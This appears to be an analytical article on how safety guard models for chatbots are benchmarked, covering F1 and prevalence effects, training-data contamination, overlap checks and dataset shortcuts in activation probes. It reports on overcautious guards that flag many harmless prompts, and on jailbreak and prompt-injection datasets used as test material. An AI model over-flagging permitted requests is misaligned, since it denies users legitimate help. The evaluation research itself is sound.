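The flag-everything guard would come last on English prompts alone, and it ranks higher overall because of the translations. In German, French and Italian, six of the 15 guards have a lower F1 than it does. This doesn't make those six guards worse in practice. A guard that catches half of the harmful messages and rarely flags harmless ones may be well worth having, but leaving harmless messages alone does little to raise F1 at this prevalence.

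F1 equals twice the number of true positives, divided by the number of flagged messages plus the number of harmful ones. Flagging one more message adds 1 to the denominator, and it adds 2 to the numerator if the message is harmful. So on average, an extra flag raises F1 whenever the chance that the message is harmful exceeds half the current F1. For a guard with an F1 of 0.80, that threshold is 40%.

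In GuardBench, 61% of prompts are harmful. Flagging a prompt raises a guard's expected F1 if the prompt's chance of being harmful is more than half of that F1, and half of F1 can never exceed 50%. When a guard has no information about whether a prompt is harmful, it therefore does better on the leaderboard by flagging it. The same policy would do badly on ToxicChat, where 7% of messages are unsafe and a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.13.

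Comparing Nvidia's two Aegis guards is close to a natural experiment, because both started from Llama Guard and differ mainly in strictness. The stricter version has higher recall on all 19 unsafe-only datasets and a higher score in all six columns of the leaderboard, so a deployer who chose by overall rank would pick it. But the permissive version has a higher F1 on ToxicChat (0.68 against 0.58) and on OpenAI's moderation set (0.76 against 0.66). It also leads on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts with alarming words. Bassani and Sanchez mention the stricter guard's low XSTest score as a possible sign of exaggerated caution.

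### Did IBM's guards generalise?

Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places when the leaderboard opened. In IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, Inkit Padhi, one of the developers, said it was good to see how well the models generalised and performed "on benchmarks we hadn't tested them on". Such generalisation would be impressive if true, because many guards are trained on the datasets used to score them.

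The claim is true of most of GuardBench, but not all. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) had already reported scores for the 3.0 models on ToxicChat, OpenAI's moderation set, HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and BeaverTails. The first four supply about a quarter of the prompts in GuardBench's English column, and BeaverTails supplies a third of the replies. Some of the earlier scores covered only part of a dataset. The ToxicChat score used 2,853 human-labelled messages, whereas GuardBench includes 5,083.

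Testing on a dataset is a much smaller problem than training on it, and the disclosed training data include no training split of a GuardBench dataset. They consist of synthetic examples and replies to HH-RLHF prompts. Padhi and colleagues had about 8,000 of these replies labelled by hand.

Both sources have some connection to the benchmark. BeaverTails also uses Anthropic's prompts, but with different replies. IBM generated new replies with its own models and Mixtral, while those in BeaverTails came from another chatbot. IBM also generated harmless prompts that sound harmful by asking Mixtral models for more prompts in XSTest's ten categories, such as homonyms and figurative language. A guard trained on them learns to handle the kinds of prompts in XSTest without seeing the test itself. XSTest makes up less than 2% of the benchmark's English prompts, so the effect on the leaderboard must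 be small.

The translated columns offer better evidence of generalisation. Prasanna Sattigeri, who led the project, told IBM Research that the team trained the guards only on English data and credited the multilingual Granite model they are built on. Granite Guardian 3.1 8B loses fewer than five points on translated prompts, which supports IBM's claim fairly well. The detailed paper covers version 3.0, and the leaderboard's top model is version 3.1. However, the newer model's card, IBM's *Granite Guardian 3.1 8B*, also describes a mix of human annotations and synthetic data, and IBM's product documentation for Granite Guardian again names HH-RLHF as the source of the annotated prompts.

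IBM's description of the benchmark is less reliable. GuardBench has no test for hallucinations, and Bassani and Sanchez deliberately excluded jailbreaks, but IBM's article says the benchmark measures how well guards detect both, as well as harmful content. A company can't use Granite Guardian's rank to judge how well the model detects hallucinations or jailbreaks. The article also says the scores cover all 40 datasets, but the six columns appear to leave out the longer conversations and three of the prompt datasets.

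### Later public comparisons

Three newer comparisons are each meant to cover something GuardBench leaves out, such as jailbreaks, speed or more recent models. All three still rely on public data.

White Circle, a company that sells moderation tools, created *CircleGuardBench*. The benchmark covers 17 categories of harm, and its harmful questions come partly from HarmBench and LMSYS's chatbot data. White Circle then had language models reword harmful requests until a version got past a target chatbot's defences. Three commercial chatbots judged the replies, and the company removed any they disagreed on. That makes the labels cleaner and probably also makes the test easier, since borderline cases are the most likely to cause disagreement.

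The rewording makes this test less familiar than a direct copy of HarmBench, but the underlying requests are still public. Developers also run the evaluation themselves and upload their results, according to White Circle's submission instructions. They can therefore try many versions of a guard before submitting one.

CircleGuardBench's overall score multiplies several F1 scores together, then applies penalties for errors and slowness. The slowest guards lose up to 30%. With three F1 scores and no errors, a slow guard with 0.90 on each would get 0.9³ × 0.7, or 0.51, about the same as a very fast guard with 0.80 on each. This may suit a company that has to answer within a fraction of a second, but a reader can't tell from the overall score whether a guard is accurate or merely quick. White Circle released the leaderboard together with two guards of its own, which it reported were ahead of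 ShieldGemma, PromptGuard and OpenAI's tools on all key measures.

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compares 14 open guards on 79,331 items from four public datasets: HarmBench, StrongREJECT, BeaverTails and RealToxicityPrompts. The total is misleading because RealToxicityPrompts supplies 85% of the items, including every safe one. Its labels come from Perspective API, an automated toxicity scorer, and Bassani and Sanchez had rejected the dataset for that reason. A guard's result therefore depends heavily on how closely it agrees with Perspective.

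Harsh and colleagues rank the guards by recall because they consider missing harmful content worse than blocking harmless content. A guard that flagged everything would rank first. Its F1 would be 0.71, higher than that of eight of the 14 guards, because 54.7% of the items are unsafe. The top-ranked guard was the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, which had a recall of 84% but flagged 46% of the safe items. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which the researchers counted as unsafe. If they had counted it as safe, the guard's recall would have been 47% and it would have ranked tenth.

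The same paper shows how much F1 depends on prevalence. Harsh and colleagues raised the Perspective score at which an item counts as unsafe from 0.3 to 0.7, which lowered the unsafe share from about 91% to 24%. Qwen3Guard's verdicts stayed the same, but its F1 fell from 0.82 to 0.49.

Some guards may have trained on the BeaverTails test items themselves, not just on data from the same source. The paper doesn't say which part of BeaverTails the researchers used, but their starting figure of 27,186 items matches the training split of the dataset's smaller release. If the items came from that split, guards trained on BeaverTails, such as GuardReasoner, may have seen many of them with their labels. Any such leakage didn't help GuardReasoner much overall. It ranked tenth, mostly because of low recall on RealToxicityPrompts.

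Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a 2026 comparison made in partnership with NVIDIA, uses the public datasets WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest. Its main score is the average of the F1 scores for prompts on the three datasets. Real users' messages matter far more than in GuardBench, because ToxicChat has a third of the weight. A guard that flagged everything would do badly, scoring 0.13 on ToxicChat and 0.62 on XSTest, so its average could not exceed 0.58 whatever it scored on WildGuardTest. Artificial Analysis also publishes recall next to specificity, the share of safe messages that a guard lets through, which makes overcautious guards easy to spot.

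Equal weighting means that a mistake on XSTest, which has 450 prompts, typically moves the average much more than a mistake on ToxicChat, which has eleven times as many. The comparison also still scores WildGuard on WildGuardTest, which comes from the same source as WildGuard's training data. NVIDIA has several guards in the comparison, though Artificial Analysis states that it did the analysis independently.

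None of these comparisons fully covers the guards now available. The GuardBench leaderboard has no entry for WildGuard, GuardReasoner, Qwen3Guard or Roblox Guard, and its detailed results are still marked "coming soon". Its newest entries are from the Granite Guardian 3.2 series, although Artificial Analysis has since tested version 4.1. Developers have to contact Bassani and Sanchez to have a model added. White Circle's *CircleGuardBench Leaderboard* lists 17 downloadable models, but only three are dedicated guards, all from Meta's Llama Guard series. The site was still running in October 2025, about four months after White Circle had last changed its code. The other two comparisons are one-off publications, and Artificial Analysis describes its own as exploratory rather than a full benchmark launch.

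A small open-source project deals with training overlap more directly. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Benchmarks & Model Cards* describes a registry of guard scores in which each entry can carry a contamination flag. The page's example is a detector of prompt injection (instructions hidden in text to hijack a chatbot). Its F1 of 0.91 is flagged because its developer trained it on the same dataset used to test it. The registry ranks two scores together only if they share the same dataset version, label rules, measure, threshold method and testing software.

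## How many points does training on a benchmark's own data add?

Training on a benchmark's training split usually adds 5 to 15 points of F1 on its test split, judging by the few comparisons that come close to isolating the effect. Copied test items seem to account for little of this gain. When researchers removed overlapping items, or used test prompts that looked less like the training data, scores fell by about four points at most.

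### A fine-tuned guard against a prompted chatbot

MD-Judge is a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, an open language model. Bassani and Sanchez also tested Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2, an ordinary chat model from the same family, with MD-Judge's safety policy as its prompt. Both models used the same policy, but only MD-Judge had been fine-tuned on labelled safety data. If the fine-tuning had produced mostly general skill, MD-Judge's lead should be about as large on unfamiliar datasets as on familiar ones.

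The table lists F1 scores (out of 100) on all 17 English GuardBench datasets that contain both safe and unsafe items. Asterisks mark the two datasets whose training splits MD-Judge was trained on.

| Dataset | MD-Judge | Mistral with MD-Judge's policy | MD-Judge's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmfulQA conversations | 67.6 | 42.7 | +24.9 |
| BeaverTails* | 88.7 | 74.0 | +14.7 |
| ToxicChat* | 81.6 | 67.1 | +14.5 |
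| DICES 350 | 34.2 | 22.5 | +11.7 |
| UnsafeQA | 84.2 | 76.9 | +7.3 |
| DICES 990 | 55.5 | 50.9 | +4.6 |
| Bot-Adversarial Dialogue | 65.2 | 61.5 | +3.7 |
| ToxiGen | 82.1 | 78.7 | +3.4 |
| DynaHate | 78.8 | 77.1 | +1.7 |
| Hatemoji Check | 86.9 | 85.3 | +1.6 |
| HateCheck | 92.1 | 90.9 | +1.2 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 77.4 | 77.9 | −0.5 |
| XSTest | 85.8 | 87.8 | −2.0 |
| ConvAbuse | 70.4 | 72.8 | −2.4 |
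| ProsocialDialog | 72.0 | 76.2 | −4.2 |
| SafeText | 42.5 | 57.9 | −15.4 |
| I-Physical-Safety | 24.3 | 45.8 | −21.5 |

MD-Judge leads by an average of 14.6 points on the two familiar datasets. Across the other 15, its mean lead is 0.9 points and its median lead is 1.6, and it is ahead on only nine.

Two datasets are weak evidence when the leads vary this much. Six of the 136 possible pairs of the 17 datasets, including the familiar pair, have an average lead of at least 14.6 points. So if familiarity made no difference, the familiar pair would still have an average lead this large about 4% of the time.

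The type of text matters too. MD-Judge leads by an average of 6.5 points on the seven unfamiliar sets of replies and conversations, so its fine-tuning probably improved its judgment of chatbot replies in general. Familiarity would then account for about 8 points of its BeaverTails lead. On the eight unfamiliar prompt sets, it trails by an average of 3.9 points, mostly because of two sets about physically dangerous advice. Without those two, it leads by an average of 0.9 points, and familiarity would account for roughly 14 points of its ToxicChat lead.

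The two models also differ in more than safety training, since the chat model had general instruction training that MD-Judge's starting point may have lacked. The wording of the policy also affects the score. The same chat model scored only 41.5 on ToxicChat with Mistral's default moderation prompt, and switching to MD-Judge's policy added 26 points without any training. Anyone who had compared MD-Judge with the chat model using Mistral's prompt would have attributed a 40-point lead to fine-tuning. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current guards.

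Toxic Chat T5, which has about a tenth of MD-Judge's parameters, is an extreme example of the same pattern. It was fine-tuned only on ToxicChat and has the highest ToxicChat score in the paper, 82.2. But it scores lower than MD-Judge on each of the other 16 datasets, with an average of 37 against MD-Judge's 69.

Fine-tuning on English data may even have lowered MD-Judge's scores in other languages. MD-Judge scores about the same as the prompted chat model on the pooled English prompts (86.1 against 85.6) but 4 to 6 points lower on the German, French, Italian and Spanish translations.

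### Changing only the training data

A cleaner test is to train the same model separately on different datasets. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) does this with LR-Guard, a guard that reasons in its internal representations instead of in written text. The paper trains one version each on Aegis 2.0, WildGuardMix and ToxicChat, using the same starting Llama model and settings, and tests every version on all three. The table gives F1 on prompts, averaged over three training runs.

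| Training data | Aegis 2.0 test | WildGuardMix test | ToxicChat test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | **88.0** | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | **88.9** | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | **83.7** |

On each test, the version trained on that test's own source scores highest, beating the better of the other two versions by 5.7 points on Aegis 2.0, 6.0 on WildGuardMix and 13.3 on ToxicChat. A buyer who saw only the ToxicChat scores would pick the version that scores lowest on the other two tests.

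The same table includes three other designs trained in the same way. One is ARBITER, a guard that writes out a harmless and a harmful reading of each prompt before deciding between them, from *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026). The other two are a larger and a smaller version of LEG, a lightweight classifier. Across the four designs and three tests, scores are higher with training on the test's own source in all twelve comparisons. The advantage ranges from 1.1 to 13.3 points, with a median of 6.0.

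These figures measure how much a guard gains from training on the benchmark's own data rather than on the best alternative dataset. They don't separate the effects of style, topics and labelling rules, and the three datasets also differ in size and quality. The large effect on ToxicChat may partly reflect how few of its messages are harmful. A guard trained on messages that are nearly all harmless learns to flag rarely, which raises precision on a test with the same mix. A deployer could get some of that benefit by adjusting the score threshold of any guard that allows it.

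Training on a benchmark's own data probably adds fewer points when a guard is also trained on many other sources. GuardReasoner's training data included ToxicChat and three other datasets, and its largest model scores 74.8 on ToxicChat, 9 points below the version of LR-Guard trained on ToxicChat alone. The two guards differ in other ways, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

### What happens when the copied items are removed?

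Some of the advantage could come from test items that leaked into the training data. In September 2026, Oblakov and colleagues checked this for their own guard, HiveTraceGuard-Pro. After training it, they scanned all 736,803 training texts for matches with the test sets.

The scan split each text into short runs of consecutive words and calculated containment, the share of a test item's runs that also occur in a training text. An item counted as overlapping if it matched a training text exactly or its containment was above a threshold. Short items had to match exactly. To check the scan, the team planted test items in the training data. The planted copies had a containment of 1.0, and copies with a fifth of the text cut off still had at least 0.7.

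The team then rescored the guard without the overlapping items.

| Test | Share overlapping | Items removed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 prompts | 21.3% | 199 exact matches | F1 unchanged at 0.823 |
| Aegis 2.0 prompts | 21.3% | 394 items with high containment (50% cut) | F1 falls from 0.823 to 0.809 |
| Russian prompt injections | 27.1% | Overlapping items, under several rules | Recall of 0.999 changes by less than 0.001 |
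| S-Eval attacks | 10.0% | The whole category that contained the overlap | Recall falls from 0.806 to 0.784 |
| ToxicChat | 3.2% | Overlapping items | F1 changes by at most 0.017 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 0.4% | Overlapping items | F1 changes by less than 0.005 |

The team's earlier screening had not removed the overlap with Aegis 2.0. They had not screened for the Russian set, and some of their training data came from the same repository as that set.

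For a measure such as recall, simple arithmetic limits how much deletion can matter. If a share *s* of the items overlaps, then:

drop after deletion = *s* × (score on overlapping items − score on the rest)

On S-Eval, the removed category made up a tenth of the attacks and had a recall of 0.996, while the rest had 0.784. The formula gives a drop of 0.1 × 0.212, or about 0.02, which matches the table. Even this drop may overstate the leakage, because the team removed a whole type of attack that may simply be easy to spot.

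The Russian result provides almost no evidence about leakage. The guard missed only four of 4,417 attacks, so its recall on the items left after deleting the copies was bound to be nearly perfect. Those items also come from a repository that supplied training data, so the guard is still being tested on a familiar source. Oblakov and colleagues warn against treating the 0.999 as an independent estimate of generalisation.

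Comparing that score with the guard's recall of 0.88 on an English version of the same attacks doesn't reliably measure the benefit of familiarity, because Qwen3Guard's smallest model, which is the same size, has an even larger gap between the two languages (0.894 against 0.73).

The exact copies from Aegis 2.0 brought no visible benefit, possibly because the training data included the prompts but not Nvidia's labels. Aegis 2.0 and HiveTraceGuard-Pro's training data both draw on Anthropic's prompts, but Oblakov and colleagues kept the labels of their own sources. Memorising a prompt with another source's label would not help a guard when Nvidia's annotators disagreed with that label. Even with the overlap, HiveTraceGuard-Pro scored lower on Aegis 2.0 prompts than ten of the other fourteen guards in the team's main comparison, though some of those guards' training data may also have overlapped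 with the benchmark.

The team rescored only one small guard, HiveTraceGuard-Pro, so the results can't be used to correct other guards' scores. They also didn't retrain it without the overlapping data, so the audit doesn't show whether those examples helped it on the rest of each test.

### Jailbreaks that look less familiar

Mohammad and Bayazıt tried a different check on HERALD, their detector that reads a chatbot's internal activations. They emphasise its score on WildJailbreak, which shares sources with HERALD's training data, WildGuardMix. To see how much the shared sources had helped, they selected 412 WildJailbreak prompts that use attack strategies missing from the training data and share very few two-word sequences with it.

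| Detector | Trained on WildGuardMix? | F1, all of WildJailbreak | F1, 412 low-overlap prompts | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HERALD | Yes | 98.4 | 95.7 | 2.7 |
| Classifier on embeddings | Yes | 94.2 | 90.1 | 4.1 |
| Classifier on changes between layers | Yes | 91.0 | 87.3 | 3.7 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | No, according to the researchers | 96.9 | 94.2 | 2.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | No, according to the researchers | 96.4 | 94.8 | 1.6 |

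The first three detectors read the activations of the chatbot OLMo2. Versions that read a Llama model instead lost between 2.7 and 3.7 points.

The two guard models also lost points, which suggests that the 412 prompts are somewhat harder for all the models. The six detectors trained on WildGuardMix, including both chatbots, lost 3.4 points on average, and the two guards lost 2.2. If the guards' drop measures the extra difficulty, close overlap with WildGuardMix added only about one point. That estimate assumes that neither guard was trained on similar material, which nobody outside Meta can confirm for Llama Guard 3.

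Mohammad and Bayazıt conclude that HERALD keeps a lead of 2.5 to 3 points over the guards on these prompts. But in their table, it leads Llama Guard 3 by only 0.9 points, down from a lead of 1.5 over the best guard on the full set. With 412 prompts, an accuracy of around 95% has a standard error of about one point, so HERALD may have no lead.

### Why deleting copies leaves the advantage in place

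Training on Aegis 2.0's own data added about 6 points to LR-Guard's score on that benchmark, while deleting overlapping items lowered HiveTraceGuard-Pro's score by at most 1.4 points. The figures come from different guards, so they can't be meaningfully subtracted, but the two findings don't conflict. Deletion removes items that a guard may have seen, but the remaining items still share authors, topics and labelling rules with the training split. In the earlier example of the twelve prompt writers, there would be no overlapping items to delete, so the guard would keep its whole advantage.

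An experiment on general language models shows that deletion can fail. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, split several benchmarks in half and trained the open model Olmo 3 on copies of one half. On MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about short stories, accuracy rose from about 66% to 87.9% on the half used for training. It rose to 87.3% on the other half, which the model had never seen.

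The training added 21 points to the score on the items in that test that were not copied. An auditor could miss this gain, because deleting every copied item would lower the score only from 87.6% to 87.3%, which might suggest that contamination hardly mattered. Accuracy on a related benchmark of detective stories did not rise, which suggests that the model learned something specific to MuSR. This evidence is weak because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the detective stories both before and after training.

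Training on rewritten versions of the MuSR items raised accuracy on the unseen half as much as training on exact copies did. Texts that only resembled the items hardly helped. In a more realistic test, Spiesberger and colleagues replaced 5% of a normal training mix with rewritten MuSR items. Accuracy on unseen items was 10 to 11 points higher than with the clean mix in all three models tested.

Training on copies of test items sometimes raises scores mainly on those items. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, exact copies raised accuracy by 17 points on the half seen in training and by only 2 points on the unseen half. *BenchGuard* (Mahmud, Rawajfih and colleagues, 2026), a study of software vulnerability detection unrelated to GuardBench, also found score inflation that disappeared on records without overlap. Deleting the copied items works well in such cases.

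Guard models probably behave more like the MuSR case. A guard assigns one of two labels, and the labelling rule is the same in a dataset's training and test splits, so whatever the guard learns about the rule applies to every test item. Memorising one programming problem helps much less with solving the next. This is still a guess, because no published experiment has trained a guard on half of a safety benchmark's test items and compared its scores on the two halves.

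### What overlap checks miss

Most checks compare runs of consecutive words, known as n-grams, where *n* is the number of words in a run. Suppose a test set contains the prompt "how can I get into my neighbour's locked house", which has nine words and so seven three-word runs. The table shows how many of those runs appear in each of three possible training prompts.

| Training prompt | Shared runs | Containment |
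|---|---|---|
| "how can I get into my neighbour's locked car" | 6 of 7 | 0.86 |
| "how can I get into my own locked house" | 4 of 7 | 0.57 |
| "what is the best way to break into the house next door" | 0 of 7 | 0 |

The third prompt asks for nearly the same thing as the test prompt, but the check finds no overlap. The second prompt is harmless, but a rule that deleted everything above 50% overlap would remove it. Oblakov and colleagues had this problem with their stricter rule. Without such prompts in its training data, a guard would be more likely to flag every prompt about locked houses.

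Checking for longer runs of matching words produces fewer false matches but misses more real ones. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), which presents a guard for AI agents, reports that the guard's training data shares no run of 10 or 13 words with two agent benchmarks. That is good evidence against long verbatim copies but little evidence about reworded ones. Such a check can also miss short prompts. One WildGuard training prompt, "How do I cut through the noise to find the truth?", has 11 words, so a check for 13-word runs would miss it even if the test set contained the identical prompt, unless the check handled short items separately.

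Word matching misses translated copies. The Russian injection set and its English counterpart contain the same 4,417 attacks. The scan by Oblakov and colleagues found 27.1% overlap between the guard's training data and the Russian set, but 0.07% for the English set, even though the training data included some of the same attacks in Russian. They point out that the low figure doesn't make the English set independent of the training data. Their scan also misses messages disguised with techniques such as swapped characters or Russian spelled in Latin letters, which make up about a tenth of the training data.

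Spiesberger and colleagues measured how much standard filters miss. They searched Olmo 3's training data for texts with content equivalent to a test problem but different wording, then ran several AI developers' published filters on the pairs they found. The best single filter caught 6.5% of the pairs for CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems. All the filters together caught 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

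Embeddings can find some of the overlap that word matching misses. An embedding model turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, so a search can find the closest training example to each test item even when the wording differs. A model trained on several languages can also match translations. *StepGuard* (2026), a paper on another guard for agents, reports that at least 99.7% of test instructions had a similarity below 0.90 to their closest training example. The similarity rose when the comparison included the descriptions of the agents' tools, and the paper acknowledges that embeddings can't show whether this overlap affected the guard's scores.

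Similarity in meaning is also a poor guide when small changes matter. A request to get into one's own house and a request to get into a neighbour's probably have similar embeddings, but a guard should treat them differently. Researchers therefore often use embeddings only to find possible duplicates. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), on a cybersecurity chatbot, describes checks for exact matches and eight-word runs, followed by an embedding search for paraphrases. Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model judge whether each close pair was really equivalent. The model wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates in a sample they had labelled by hand, but it missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which one problem only partly covered the other.

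All of these checks require the training data, so outsiders can't run them on guards such as Qwen3Guard or the later Llama Guard models, but they can compare scores across benchmarks. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a second benchmark from the same field next to the main one, since a gain on only one suggests that the model has learned the benchmark more than the task. For guard models, the second benchmark would need different authors, prompts and labelling rules from the first, and many public safety datasets share at least one of these.

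## Why do classifiers fail on data from a new source?

A classifier trained on a mix of public datasets can learn to recognise the datasets instead of the harm in them. That raises its score on more data from the same sources but doesn't help on data from a new source. In the main study of this problem, AUROC was 8.0 to 16.5 points lower on datasets left out of training than in the usual test. It is still unclear how much of that gap comes from recognising sources, and in another study small classifiers handled new datasets much better.

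### Recognising the source

Suppose a team collects 1,000 harmless messages from an office email archive and 1,000 harmful requests from a published list. Every email begins with "Subject:" and none of the requests do. A classifier that checks for that word labels all 2,000 messages correctly without learning anything about harm. If the team shuffles the messages and keeps 400 for testing, the classifier gets those right too. But it would also label an email containing malicious instructions as harmless, because that email begins with "Subject:" as well.

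A cue like this is a dataset shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label only because of which datasets are in the training mix. Shortcuts are easiest to learn when each source contains only harmful or only harmless messages, which is common in safety data. For example, AdvBench contains only harmful requests, while Dolly contains ordinary instructions that researchers use as harmless examples.

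### Leaving out one dataset at a time

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures how much this kind of data inflates test scores. It combines 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 messages in total, 47% of them harmful. The harmful messages include plain requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections hidden in emails, code and tool outputs. Most of the harmless ones are emails from the energy company Enron and ordinary instructions to chatbots.

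The classifiers are linear probes, which work from a language model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) instead of the text. For each message, Fomin recorded the activations at the end of the user's text, which are 4,096 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B. Fomin then used logistic regression to fit a weight for each number, leaving the language model unchanged. The weighted sum determines the score.

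Fomin tested the probes with ordinary five-fold cross-validation and with leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation. Cross-validation shuffles all the messages into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four, so each dataset appears in both training and testing. LODO tests on each dataset after training on all the others. Fomin merged two similar password datasets, so LODO had 17 rounds.

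| Language model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, LODO | Published gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 (16.9 from the rounded scores) |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of harmful–harmless pairs that the probe put in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

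A classifier could score well in cross-validation just by recognizing each message's source. Six of the 17 datasets contain only harmful messages and five contain only harmless ones. Guessing the more common label in each message's source would be right 90% of the time, and scoring each message by the share of harmful messages in its source would give an AUROC of about 0.97. This information doesn't help under LODO, because the classifier is tested on a source that was not in its training data.

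Some of the drop may come from how the LODO figure is calculated. It pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, which may not use the same scale. If one probe generally gives higher scores than another, some pairs of examples from different datasets will be in the wrong order even when each probe ranks the dataset it is tested on well. The table avoids this pooling by giving accuracy separately for each of the six datasets with official test splits, using Llama-3.1-8B.

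| Dataset | Share harmful | Accuracy on official test split | Accuracy under LODO | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav (prompt injections) | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks) | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron (office email) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset (prompt injections) | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
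| SafeGuard (manipulated context) | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns come from different messages, so small gaps between them are weak evidence of a real difference. The deepset test split has only 116 items, which gives its accuracy a standard error of almost four percentage points.

The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of Enron emails when Enron was in its training data and 17.4% when it was not, which would worry a company that wants to screen email. A likely reason is that most of the remaining emails in the training data came from two prompt injection datasets in which at least 95% of the messages are harmful, so the probe learned to treat "Subject:" as a sign of an attack rather than of a harmless message.

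Datasets with only one label can't explain the whole gap, though. Across five datasets that contain both harmful and harmless messages, the average gap was still 12.5 points. Recognising that a message comes from jayavibhav doesn't help to label it, because half of that dataset's messages are harmful. The probe must have learned something else that works only within that dataset, perhaps its writers' style or its labelling rules.

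The average gap also poorly predicts the gap on any particular new source. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain plainly harmful requests, yet the Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 90.8% of those in AdvBench and 42.8% of those in HarmBench when each dataset was left out of training. On InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in tool outputs, recall was 98.9% with Llama-3.1-8B and 0% with Qwen-3.5-2B.

### Which features depend on a single dataset?

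To look for shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that translates activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept, such as role-play or explosives. A probe trained on these features gives each one a weight, and the test measures how much of that weight survives when a dataset is removed:

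retention of feature *j* = the smallest value, over all datasets *i*, of (weight of *j* without dataset *i*) / (weight of *j* with all datasets)

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, 1.9 without Dolly and 0.06 without jayavibhav. If no other removal lowers the weight further, the feature's retention is 0.06 / 2.0, or 0.03. Fomin found a feature with retention of about 0.03 that depended almost entirely on jayavibhav. Negative retention means that the feature switched from evidence of harm to evidence against it, or the reverse.

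Fomin counted features with retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. By that rule, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B (28%), as were 22 of 50 for Gemma-3-27B (44%). The cut-off is arbitrary, and the Llama figure would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on harmful messages as on harmless ones. Someone who checked only how often each feature was active would have mistaken these six for real signs of harm.

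A separate classifier trained on the same features identified a message's source correctly 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among the 18 sources. Information about the source is therefore easy to find in the activations, although this doesn't show that the harm classifier used it.

Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is spurious. Mosscap accounts for six of the 14 Llama shortcuts, and it supplies almost all the password extraction attacks. A feature that responds to requests for a password would lose much of its weight without Mosscap, even though it detects a real kind of attack.

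When Fomin removed all 14 features, the average AUROC on mixed datasets under LODO fell only from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features seem to have taken over their role. For this reason, Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. The result doesn't rule shortcuts out either, because this average compares harmful and harmless messages within the same dataset. It would not reflect a cue that raises or lowers the scores of a whole dataset equally.

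### Attempts to close the gap

Fomin tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Gemma-3-27B.

| Remedy | Change in the overall LODO result (points) |
|---|---|
| Train against a second classifier that tries to name the source | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the source | −1.75 |
| Give messages from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| The same, with a milder adjustment | −0.5 |
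| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance harmful and harmless messages within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Remove the shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 |

None came close to restoring the cross-validation result. Fomin tuned the methods only moderately, so better settings may exist.

The failure of the second remedy suggests that the problem is difficult because the directions that identify the source also carry some information about harm. Removing 16 random directions instead lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points on average. The remedy's effect also varied widely between datasets, with accuracy rising by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of malicious emails, and falling by 34.4 points on InjecAgent.

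*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) describes a later method that helped more. It adds a short instruction after the user's message that asks the language model to classify the message, then reads the activations at the end of that instruction. Under LODO on 13 datasets, this raised average AUROC by up to about 4 points. Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign".

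Naming the real labels did help when the probe was allowed to flag only 1% of harmless messages. With Llama-3.1-8B, it raised average recall on unseen datasets from 31% to 51%, but the probe still missed about half of the attacks. David and Fomin don't claim to have eliminated the gap.

### Harmless requests in familiar wording

A more direct test for shortcuts changes the meaning of a request but keeps its wording as similar as possible. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran this test on probes trained on one harmful dataset and one harmless one. GPT-4o rewrote the harmful requests as harmless ones with the same grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the rewritten requests as harmful.

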